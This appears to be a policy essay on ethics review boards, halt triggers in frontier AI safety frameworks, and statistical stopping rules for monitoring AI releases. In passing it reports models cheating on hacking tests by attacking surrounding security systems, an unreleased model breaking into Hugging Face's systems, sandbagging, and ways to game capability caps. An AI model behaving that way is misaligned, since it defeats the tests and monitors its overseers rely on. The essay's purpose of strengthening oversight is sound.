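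By November 2024 the scheme had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million in research funds, according to a letter to the US National Science Foundation from Stanford HAI (2024), which awards the grants. Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. One team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised from the examples on the form that someone could use it to design poisons. The researchers promised to monitor its use, but the panel wanted more, so they consulted federal officials and industry leaders. They found the existing guidance inadequate and came back for help. Stanford then began work on its own framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

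If the panel decides that no reasonable safeguard is enough, it tells the institute, which makes the final decision on funding. An AI company could create a similar checkpoint by withholding the computing capacity for a launch until the review is finished. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies might tie review to staff positions.

The review also has to come early. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began enforcing ethics guidelines on submitted papers in 2021. According to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), it rejected one paper on ethical grounds that year and accepted several others conditionally. By the time reviewers see a paper, its authors have finished the research, and reviewers can do little about how they did it. Reviewers who first see a model in the week before launch could likewise do little about how it was developed.

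Review can be quick at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. Its staff build many of its AI tools, and in 2022 it set up a board to assess them. *Embedding Internal Accountability Into Health Care Institutions* (Loufek, Vidal and colleagues, 2024) reports that a regulatory expert can handle a simple tool in about 30 minutes once the team has gathered its evidence. A full review takes around two weeks and at least one board meeting. The board had received about 300 requests and reviewed about 150, roughly 15% of them in full, though the article prints all three figures with question marks.

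The Mayo board mainly decides whether a tool counts as a medical device under FDA rules and recommends ways to control its risks. Most of its voting members are doctors at the clinic. An AI company could separate simple cases from difficult ones, as the board does, but it would need more independent reviewers who can ask whether a product should launch at all.

### Designing the board

Schuett and colleagues' *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) sets out the choices a company faces when it creates a board. The company first has to decide what the board is for. The board might advise the directors, interpret the company's ethical principles, examine how the company manages risk, or review individual releases. Reviewing releases takes far more time and information than giving general advice.

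The next choice is whether the board sits inside or outside the company. Employees on an internal board can more easily get information and understand how the company works, but management can disband the board whenever it likes. An external board, which can be a separate legal entity under contract with the company, is more independent, and it could serve several companies and build up expertise. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to agree to an external board because it would limit their control.

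They found that most of the boards they examined had 10 to 20 members. They recommend a mix of technical, ethical and legal expertise, and suggest that a special committee choose the first members, because a bad start can make the whole board fail. After that, the board is more independent if it picks its own new members. Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct. A decision that the company disliked should never be grounds for removal.

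Voting rules can decide a case by themselves. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board may be unable to act if it needs a very large majority or very high attendance. In a launch review, a split board holds the model back if the company needs a majority vote to launch, as researchers do under the Common Rule, but lets it go out if the board needs a majority to block. The board should also be able to call its own emergency meetings, since a company in trouble may prefer not to call them.

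The board needs staff, outside experts and money that the company can't cut off in a dispute. It also needs its own sources of information, such as direct conversations with employees, because managers may leave out bad news or bury it in a long document.

The hardest choice is whether to make the board's decisions binding on the company. When Schuett and colleagues wrote, only Meta's Oversight Board could make binding decisions, and those concerned social media posts. A contract can make a decision legally binding, but if the company ignores it, a court will usually award compensation rather than stop the launch, and a rich company might be willing to pay. Rights written into the company's charter or attached to a special class of shares are easier to enforce. A board without legal power can still publish its objections, or its members can resign.

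### How Google's and Axon's boards failed

In March 2019, Google announced an outside council on AI, with eight members and four meetings planned for that year. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) reports that almost a thousand Google employees, academics and others in the industry signed a letter against its membership. The objections centred on two members, the president of a conservative think tank and the head of a drone company. On 4 April, Google added a note to its original announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), saying that the council couldn't function as planned and that Google was ending it. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) reports that the council lasted "barely more than one week".

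Choosing members more carefully might have avoided the dispute. But any serious board will eventually anger someone, and Google could close this one at will by updating a web page. A charter guaranteeing the council a fixed term would at least have forced the company to work through the dispute.

The board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, lasted much longer. In the spring of 2022 the company asked it about a small pilot of drones armed with Tasers. The members voted 8–4 against the pilot, according to a statement quoted by AI News. A few weeks later Axon announced a much bigger plan to develop the drones and place them in schools and other possible targets for mass shootings, surrounded by live-streaming cameras.

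The board's chair, Barry Friedman, recounts in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he "begged" the chief executive not to announce the plan without consulting the board, a step the company's own operating principles required. Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. They wrote in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had joined because they believed they could influence the company, and that they did influence it for a time.

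Axon halted the project the same day (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). The resignations stopped the project after the vote had failed to. But members can resign only once, and their departure left Axon without most of the people who had objected. Axon later bought a company that makes military drones.

The members of Axon's ethics board knew that their role was advisory, and the company had rejected their advice before. This time it also broke its promise to consult them, and there was no penalty for doing so. A company that wants to keep its reviewers' advice non-binding could still agree to wait a fixed period after a negative vote, and to publish the vote and its reply before going ahead. That would have given Axon's board members a chance to make their case in public without resigning.

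### A worked example: a companion chatbot for teenagers

A hypothetical company plans to launch a companion chatbot, a program that acts as a friend and remembers earlier conversations, for anyone aged 13 or over. The chatbot is free, and a paid version allows longer chats. The company's file includes a test of single messages, in which the chatbot nearly always provided a crisis line when a user mentioned suicide. Users enter their own date of birth. The company wants to open the service to everybody next month.

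A lonely 15-year-old might get some comfort from the chatbot, or use it to practise a difficult conversation. But the company earns more when the teenager stays longer, which may be bad for the teenager. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) argue in *Alignment Plausibility* that commercial pressure to keep users engaged conflicts with good psychological support, which sometimes means challenging people or declining to reassure them. The reviewers would ask which measures the company used to train the chatbot and which it uses to judge the product team. If the main measure is time spent talking, the company has a reason to encourage the dependence it should prevent.

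The teenagers will have accepted the terms of service, but that is weak evidence of informed agreement, as it was at Facebook. Most of their parents will not know about the chatbot. Their friends and classmates will not have agreed to anything, though the chatbot may store many details of their private lives.

The test results don't show what happens to users in distress. Williams and colleagues warn that over weeks and months a chatbot can make someone dependent on it, displace their human relationships or reinforce distorted beliefs. A reviewer might find nothing wrong with any single reply. The company therefore needs to test long series of conversations and have clinicians look for these patterns, which it hasn't done.

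The company can switch the chatbot off, but that can't undo self-harm or suicide. A halt also carries some risk, because a teenager who has come to rely on the chatbot may take its sudden loss badly. Before launch, the reviewers should therefore ask for a plan for withdrawing the chatbot.

The company might reply that teenagers already use general chatbots for companionship, and that many of these chatbots have fewer safeguards. This is a fair argument against refusing the release outright, but it doesn't justify opening the service to every 13-year-old next month, because the company has no evidence yet that its product is safer over time than the ones it would replace.

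A sensible verdict would be to refuse the general release and approve a limited first stage, on these conditions:

- Adults can join, along with a small group of 16- and 17-year-olds who agree to take part and have a parent's permission. The company checks ages by some method other than asking.
- The company chooses the teenagers at random from a waiting list, so that it can compare them with those still waiting.
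- It stops using time spent as a target for training the chatbot or rewarding staff.
- Clinicians review long conversations from consenting users, and trained people are available when the chatbot detects a crisis.
- Users, parents and teachers can report harm directly to the reviewers as well as to the company.
- If the company ends the service, it gives users notice and helps those who are struggling to find support from people.
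- The first stage lasts at least three months, and the company needs a new vote before it admits more teenagers or anyone under 16.

Three months is a judgement call, long enough for some dependence to develop but probably too short to show its full effects. Reviewers who think the risk to any teenager is too high could reasonably insist on an adults-only stage first, and the minutes should record their dissent. If the company refused to stop training the model to maximise the time users spend on it, the verdict should change to a refusal, because monitoring would not remove the conflict between the company's income and its users' welfare.

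## Writing the conditions for a halt in advance

The reviewers of the companion chatbot set conditions for running its first stage but didn't decide what would end it early. Suppose two of the first 200 teenagers harm themselves in the second month. The company could say that lonely teenagers are at higher risk anyway, and a critic could reply that the chatbot made them lonelier. If nobody has agreed how many cases would end the stage, the company will decide after seeing the number, when it has a strong reason to find it acceptable.

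Fixing the limit beforehand removes that choice and lets outsiders check whether the company kept its word. But people write these limits when they know least. According to the log of past changes in Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in October 2024 the company stopped fixing its tests in advance, partly because predefined tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative". Its staff would instead have to make a positive case that a model was still well short of each danger level.

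In the same revision, Anthropic loosened a limit on models that can copy themselves and survive without help. Reaching that limit had automatically triggered stricter safeguards, but would now lead only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said the abilities it originally had in mind didn't justify the stricter safeguards, which may well be true. It has also revised its definition of automated AI research twice since February 2026. The latest revision excludes cases in which AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are slowing.

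Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows such changes. A model that reaches an "alert threshold" gets a closer assessment, and if staff conclude that it is still far from dangerous, they may change the threshold.

Any of these changes could be an honest correction, but if the company makes it while a model is close to the limit, an outsider can't tell whether it was made for convenience. A company could still learn from experience by applying looser limits only to its next model and stricter ones immediately.

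### What a usable trigger contains

A trigger that people can act on under pressure, together with the response to it, needs six parts:

- An observable measure, which two people would read the same way. "Signs of dangerous behaviour" is too vague, but staff can count attempts to reach a computer outside the test.
- A limit on that measure, such as one attempt, or 20 failures in 1,000 tests.
- A default action, which follows unless somebody decides otherwise. Without one, a company can continue simply by not holding a meeting.
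- A named decider, with a deputy for when that person is on a plane.
- A deadline for the decision.
- A bar on changing the measure or the limit for this model once its results are in.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a company rule with most of these parts. The rule followed an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Automated monitors now watch models that use tools during training and testing. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

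The default is to pause, so doubt favours safety. The rule's main weaknesses are that three teams share the decision and that OpenAI can retune the monitors at will. It also stops only one activity inside the company and does not apply to releases. By November OpenAI had automated part of the response, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If monitoring shows that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. For research work, OpenAI can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

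### Triggers based on capabilities and safeguards

Most AI companies with a safety framework build it around capability thresholds, the levels of skill at which a model could help cause severe harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists these thresholds among the features that twelve companies' policies share. A halt should follow when a model reaches a threshold before the matching safeguards are ready.

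OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the bluntest clause of this kind. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be good enough for that level. In cybersecurity, a model is at the Critical level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

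OpenAI first had to apply the clause in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI introduced stricter security controls and paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet them, while other work on the model continued. This arguably satisfies the clause, because OpenAI had now specified some controls. But most people who read "halt further development" in 2025 would have expected all development of the model to stop.

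OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still planning the update on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at that level and judged the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI therefore decided what the Critical level required while a Critical model was waiting for release, which writing the rules in advance should prevent.

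Google's clause governs releases more than development. If a model could give serious help to someone planning a cyberattack or a chemical attack, Google may release it only after an internal body judges that the risk remaining after safeguards against misuse is acceptable. Google doesn't require those safeguards for internal use or further training, although it does expect the model's weights to be protected.

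A halt could also follow when a safeguard exists but fails its tests. OpenAI's framework calls for a way to measure each safeguard and a threshold for how well it must work. Missing a threshold would be a good trigger if OpenAI published the thresholds. In its September announcement, the company reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI didn't say what figure would have been too low. Two years earlier, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) had promised a framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches".

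*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes much the same complaint about the 2025 framework. The article calls the new structure better than the old one, but objects that OpenAI hasn't said how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers. Testers could check this by running the same attacks against the old and new filters. But Anthropic doesn't commit to a halt if the new filters do worse, and it says it can't guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting.

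### Triggers based on behaviour, harm and missing evidence

A new model can stay below every capability threshold and still behave worse than the one it replaces. It might ignore instructions more often, or hide its mistakes. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misaligned behaviour significantly greater than those it has already analysed in public. The clause requires only publication, so staff can keep using the model in the meantime.

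When Google assesses a model that might evade human control, it considers the model's tendencies and any past incidents, and it requires stronger safeguards if that record is worse. It doesn't say how much worse the record has to be.

OpenAI has shown that directly comparing two models is practical. It gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks and left them an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Before running such a test, a company could write a rule to hold the release if the new model cheats more often than the old one. The model that OpenAI shelved in the autumn had raised similar concerns. The rule would need a margin for chance differences and a way to deal with models that suspect they are being tested.

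Harm from a model already in use is the trigger most like those in clinical trials, and the companies' clauses on it are the weakest. Google says it "may" update its risk assessments and safeguards after incidents, and that material changes to its safety arguments go back to the internal body for review, but neither step takes a model off the market.

The frameworks also concentrate on disasters. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A teenager harming herself after months with a chatbot falls far below this threshold, though OpenAI says that other safety work covers smaller harms. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, also covered persuasion, and defined the Critical level as a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025, arguing that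 persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that much of the problem needed a response from society. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society should respond but didn't think this excused OpenAI. Google still has what it calls an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation.

The remaining trigger is missing or unreliable evidence. OpenAI has a useful clause on sandbagging, which is when a model performs worse on a test than it can. The company must either find a testing method that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes further and argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning,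 a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success. If OpenAI made this binding, a missing document would be enough to stop a training run.

Anthropic has found it hard to prove that a model is below a threshold. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached its limit for automated AI research, but admitted that this conclusion relied on "assessments that are more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, as it had promised to do for stronger models. This was better than relying on subjective judgement alone, but the release didn't depend on an outsider finding the report convincing.

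A stopping rule could treat an overdue test result as a failed one until it arrives. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It judged that the delay posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't rush. The delay probably did no harm, but missing the deadline carried no consequence.

### How the promises to pause have changed

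All three companies once made a fairly direct promise to stop, and later revisions have added conditions or replaced it.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The company kept such a commitment through its 2024 and 2025 revisions and dropped it in version 3.0, in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, calls version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations by itself.

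Anthropic's reason for no longer binding itself to pause is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it paused and others didn't, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

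Critics felt misled, and one participant in the debate on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless.

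The critics have the stronger argument about trust. Competition was the obvious reason Anthropic might want to escape the promise, so a promise that lapses under competition never gave much assurance. But Anthropic changed the policy openly, which is more honest than keeping the clause and ignoring it once it applied, and it says the situation it feared hadn't yet arisen.

The company has also delayed work without having promised to. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would begin the main training of its next model at least six weeks late (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, but no test result would extend the wait. An earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argued for slowing down enough to make models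 safe, but said this didn't mean halting training. Voluntary delays like these are welcome, but outsiders can't predict when the next one will come or hold the company to it.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed further development of a model only if its risk scored "high" or lower with safeguards in place. The 2025 version replaced that ceiling with an instruction to halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it wanted a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced another rewrite in August 2026 because models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

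Under Google's original framework of May 2024, the company would put further deployment or development on hold, or take other steps such as more precise testing, if a model reached a warning level before its safeguards were ready. The April 2026 version instead lists the conditions under which Google will accept a risk. The change brought some gains, such as explicit conditions for accepting the risk that a model might undermine human control, which the September 2025 version lacked. But the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found the section on governance thin, and objected that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability. The framework leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which does not tell outsiders whom to hold responsible.

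### When a rival releases first

Each company has also written down how a competitor's behaviour can affect its own limits.

| Company | When the clause applies | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It has rigorously confirmed that a rival released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards in that area | It must admit the change publicly, not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
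| Google | Another public model is similarly capable and has weaker safeguards | Count the added risk of its own release as low | The internal body must accept the remaining risk |
| Anthropic | Risk across the industry is high, and its case for going ahead rests largely on how little its own models add | Go ahead | It must explain the comparison, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve |

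Anthropic also promises to delay in two cases. The first is if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safeguards, in which case it will delay until its own are as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which Anthropic considered likely enough to prepare for. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but doesn't commit to doing so.

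These clauses make some sense for deliberate misuse. A criminal will choose the least protected model available, so strict filters on other models may achieve little. The case for them is much weaker for a model that might act against its developer's wishes. If a rival's model has already broken into someone's computers, another model that does the same adds to the damage. Google seems to accept this distinction, because it lists other companies' models as a factor when it judges safeguards against misuse, but not when it judges safeguards against a model that evades control. OpenAI's clause covers all its risk categories, including AI that improves itself.

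Even OpenAI's conditions, the strictest on paper, would let every other company lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one. In every case, the company that wants to release decides whether its rival has been careless enough to justify lowering safeguards. An outside board could make that judgment instead and publish it before the company lowers its safeguards.

### Capping capability by perplexity

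In November 2026 OpenAI suggested limits that all the leading companies would share, so that no company would have to stop alone. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as the common measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

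Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Models actually work with tokens, which are often pieces of words.) If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n words that really came next, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n].

Suppose a model predicts two words, giving the correct word a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second. Its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had guessed among four equally likely words each time. Better prediction means lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would be a minimum perplexity for every company's models.

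Perplexity is an attractive measure because developers can easily track it throughout training, long before they can test whether a model can hack a bank. Altman and Brockman proposed that limits should rise over time, and that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their reason for wanting a limit even on well-behaved AI, which is that something far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control".

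In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way "of saying there are no limits". That seems about right if the companies decide for themselves when to raise a limit, but too harsh if someone outside the companies decides.

A limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would miss much of what makes models capable. Developers usually follow training on text prediction with reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text. Giving models tools or having them work in teams also adds abilities that perplexity doesn't measure.

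The measure would also be easy to game. A company might leave a subject out of the early training and teach it later, or train the model to predict the test passages badly. Even honest companies would have to agree on which passages to use and, because they divide text into tokens differently, on a common unit such as the character.

The most serious drawback of a perplexity cap is probably that it could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, since that might be the easiest way to improve a model without breaking the limit. When OpenAI slowed its own work in August, it paused reinforcement learning runs because it regarded them as among its riskiest work.

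Perplexity would work better as a prompt for an interim look. If a model's perplexity on text kept secret by an outside body fell below an agreed figure during training, the developer would have to finish a set of capability and behaviour tests before continuing. A company that gamed the measure would avoid only this early warning, because the other triggers would still apply. The companies would still have to agree on the figure. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* says OpenAI is bound to discover how difficult it is to get all the leading developers to agree on how to pace AI.

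### A vague promise made into a stopping rule

OpenAI's framework promises that if the company finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", it will check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't define reasonable evidence, so nobody could show that OpenAI had broken this promise. The company could also keep selling the model throughout the review.

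Suppose a company has released a model with strong hacking skills to 50,000 customers, and plans to open it to everyone in three months. Filters should stop the model from writing attack code for people who aren't entitled to it. The company and its monitoring board could replace the promise with this rule, whose numbers are only illustrations:

1. Every Monday, outside testers send the model 1,000 forbidden requests, disguised with the latest jailbreaks. They count the answers that contain working attack code.
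2. The limit is 20 such answers. A single jailbreak that works on more than half the requests it disguises also breaks the limit.
3. If a result breaks the limit, the company admits no new customers from that moment. If results haven't arrived by noon on Tuesday, the same freeze applies until they do.
4. The chair of the monitoring board, or a named deputy, has 48 hours to decide whether the test itself went wrong, for example because the testers used an account with special permissions. The chair gives written reasons.
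5. If the chair confirms the result, or doesn't decide in time, the company switches off the model's hacking functions for all customers. They stay off until the filters pass a new test.
6. Nobody may change the requests' subject matter, the grading instructions or the limit for this model after the first customer gets access, except to make them stricter.

In the fifth week, 31 answers contain working attack code. The company freezes admissions and complains to the chair that 14 of the 31 reproduce code that anyone can find online. Without those, the count would be 17, and the release could continue. The grading instructions, which the company accepted before launch, count all working attack code, whether or not someone has published it before. The testers made no mistake, so the chair confirms the result, though the company may be right that the 14 answers are harmless, and the hacking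 functions are turned off. The company can ask the board to exclude published code from the count for its next model.

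## Setting statistical limits for monitoring a release

The rule for the hacking model allowed up to 20 answers with working attack code in each weekly test of 1,000 requests. Suppose the model averages 14 such answers a week, a rate that both the company and the board accept. The count will still exceed 20 by chance in about 5% of weeks. Over the 13 tests in the three months before general release, the probability of at least one such false alarm is nearly 50%.

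Trial boards have a milder version of this problem, because each look at the data includes everything from the earlier looks. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large at most 5% of the time. *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of University of Washington course slides, gives the chance of a false alarm when a board applies this 5% level at every look and the treatment does nothing. The chance is 8.3% with two equally spaced looks, 14.2% with five, and 24.8% with 20.

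Watching many kinds of harm also raises the chance of a false alarm. A board that checks 20 unrelated harms once each at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one. The FDA warns boards about this in its 2006 guidance, but it also wants them to see harms that nobody listed in advance.

### Limits for a planned number of looks

Statisticians solve the problem by requiring stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial stays at 5%. The table gives three well-known sets of limits for five equally spaced looks. Each figure is the Z-score, in either direction, at which the board would consider stopping.

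| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

With a single look, the Z-score limit would be 1.96. Pocock's method uses the same higher limit at every look, which chance alone would reach only 1.58% of the time, according to the textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols*. This makes it fairly easy to stop early, but a trial with a Z-score of 2.2 at its last look fails, though it would have passed without the earlier looks. Pocock himself recommends against the method.

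The O'Brien-Fleming limits start very high, at 4.56, and fall in proportion to one over the square root of the look number, so the second is 4.56/√2 = 3.23. They require few extra patients. In one of the Washington examples, a trial with a single analysis needs 165 patients in each group. With four looks, it needs 168 under O'Brien-Fleming-type limits and 195 under Pocock-type limits.

The Haybittle-Peto limits are the simplest to use, but they keep the overall false alarm rate only roughly at 5%. Because the limit drops suddenly at the end, a treatment could fail with a score of 2.9 at the fourth look and then pass with 2.1 at the fifth, even though the evidence for it has weakened.

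Some results easily exceed all of these limits. In a trial of whether the drug AZT could stop mothers from passing HIV to their babies, 13 babies in the treated group and 40 in the placebo group had the virus after 363 of the planned 636 births, which gave a Z-score of 4.03.

For an AI release, the O'Brien-Fleming limits would suit a decision to widen access, because they make a company wait unless the early evidence is overwhelming. Pocock's flat limit is better for detecting harm, because a board using O'Brien-Fleming would need a Z-score of 4.56 at its first look and would almost never halt a release in the first weeks.

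### Spreading the allowed error over time

All three methods assume the board knows how many looks it will take. In 1983 the statisticians Lan and DeMets removed that requirement. Under their method, the board decides in advance how much of the allowed error it may have used by each point in the trial, then calculates the limit for each look when it happens.

The most popular spending plan behaves much like the O'Brien-Fleming limits. For a trial that allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit, the total spent by time t is

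α*(t) = 2[1 − Φ(2.2414/√t)].

Here t is the share of the planned information collected so far, such as 58 deaths out of 200, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

In the University of Washington's worked example, the board first looks at the data after 58 of 200 expected deaths, so t is 0.29. The formula allows a cumulative false-positive probability of only 0.003% at that point, which gives a limit of 4.00. At the second look, after 110 deaths, the cumulative probability may reach 0.25%, and the limit is 2.81. At the final look, it may reach the full 2.5%, and the limit is 1.97.

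The method has two weaknesses that would matter for AI. The board has to guess the final total to calculate t, and the heart drug trial's board had to cut its estimate from 425 deaths and cardiac arrests to 300 during the trial. The method also assumes that the timing of the looks doesn't depend on the results. Any sensible AI board would break this assumption by calling an extra meeting when the latest figures looked alarming.

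### Why the limit for harm is looser

The FDA advises that it is "usually appropriate to demand less rigorous proof of harm" than of benefit before stopping a trial. *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*, a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, reports the same advice in the 2024 draft. When the heart drug trial continued with moricizine alone, its board allowed a 5% chance of wrongly finding harm, but only a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding benefit.

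To stop a trial for benefit, a board needs evidence strong enough to convince doctors who will treat thousands of patients based on it. To stop for harm, it needs only enough evidence to make it wrong to keep giving participants the drug. The FDA makes an exception when the treatment also seems to be working, since the board may then need to measure the harm more precisely to weigh it against the benefit.

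If a board stops a trial for benefit before the results reach the statistical limit, the trial loses its protection against a false positive. An AI board that widened access before the results reached its limit would lose the same protection.

### A staged release, worked through

An AI company can count incidents continuously, so its board may prefer a test it can update after every incident. The statistician Abraham Wald devised one in the 1940s. When researchers later tried it on US vaccine records, it detected a known bowel complication of a rotavirus vaccine after only 2,589 doses, according to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*.

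Suppose a company releases an AI agent to a limited group. A serious incident is one where the agent does real damage the user didn't authorise, such as deleting a firm's records. Before launch, the board and the company agree that one serious incident per million conversations is acceptable and three per million is not. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missed harm. A halt means suspending the agent for everyone in the group.

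Wald's test compares how well the two rates explain the incidents so far. If rare incidents happen independently and the expected number is a, the probability of seeing exactly n is e^(−a)aⁿ/n!, the Poisson distribution. After m million conversations, the expected number is m at the acceptable rate and 3m at the unacceptable one. Dividing the second probability by the first leaves

likelihood ratio = 3ⁿe^(−2m).

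Taking the natural logarithm turns this into a running score:

score = 1.0986n − 2m.

Each incident adds about 1.1 to the score, and each million conversations takes away 2. *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a set of teaching notes, gives the two limits. If α is the false alarm rate and β the missed harm rate, then

- halt at ln[(1 − β)/α] = ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 or more;
- widen access at ln[β/(1 − α)] = ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25 or less.

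Between these limits, the release stays at its present size and the board keeps counting. Five incidents in the first million conversations give a score of 3.49, so the board halts the release. Four give 2.39, so it continues. With no incidents at all, the company can widen access after about 1.13 million conversations. The full rule fits in a small table that anyone can check:

| Incidents so far | Halt if they occur within | Otherwise widen access at |
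|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.13 million conversations |
| 1 | – | 1.67 million |
| 2 | – | 2.22 million |
| 3 | 0.20 million | 2.77 million |
| 4 | 0.75 million | 3.32 million |
| 5 | 1.30 million | 3.87 million |

The board needs a little over two million conversations on average to decide, whichever of the two rates is true. An agent with the unacceptable rate would cause about six serious incidents in that time. Peskir and Shiryaev (2000) proved in *Sequential Testing Problems for Poisson Processes* that, for counts of this kind, no other test with the same error rates would be faster on average. If six incidents are too many, the company has to start with a safer agent or limit what the agent can do.

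The incident rate measured when a release is halted, such as five incidents per million, is probably an overestimate, as is the measured benefit in trials stopped early for benefit.

### What happens when the assumptions change

The gap between the two rates matters most, because a smaller difference takes more conversations to detect. If the board decides that two incidents per million is unacceptable, the score becomes 0.6931n − m. Even with no incidents, the company then has to wait for 2.25 million conversations before widening access. If the agent's true rate is the acceptable one, the average wait for a decision roughly triples, to more than six million conversations.

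Under the original rule, an agent whose true rate is two per million has about an even chance of a halt. This is reasonable if the board has no strong view about rates between one and three per million, but the stated error rates apply only at the two rates the board chose.

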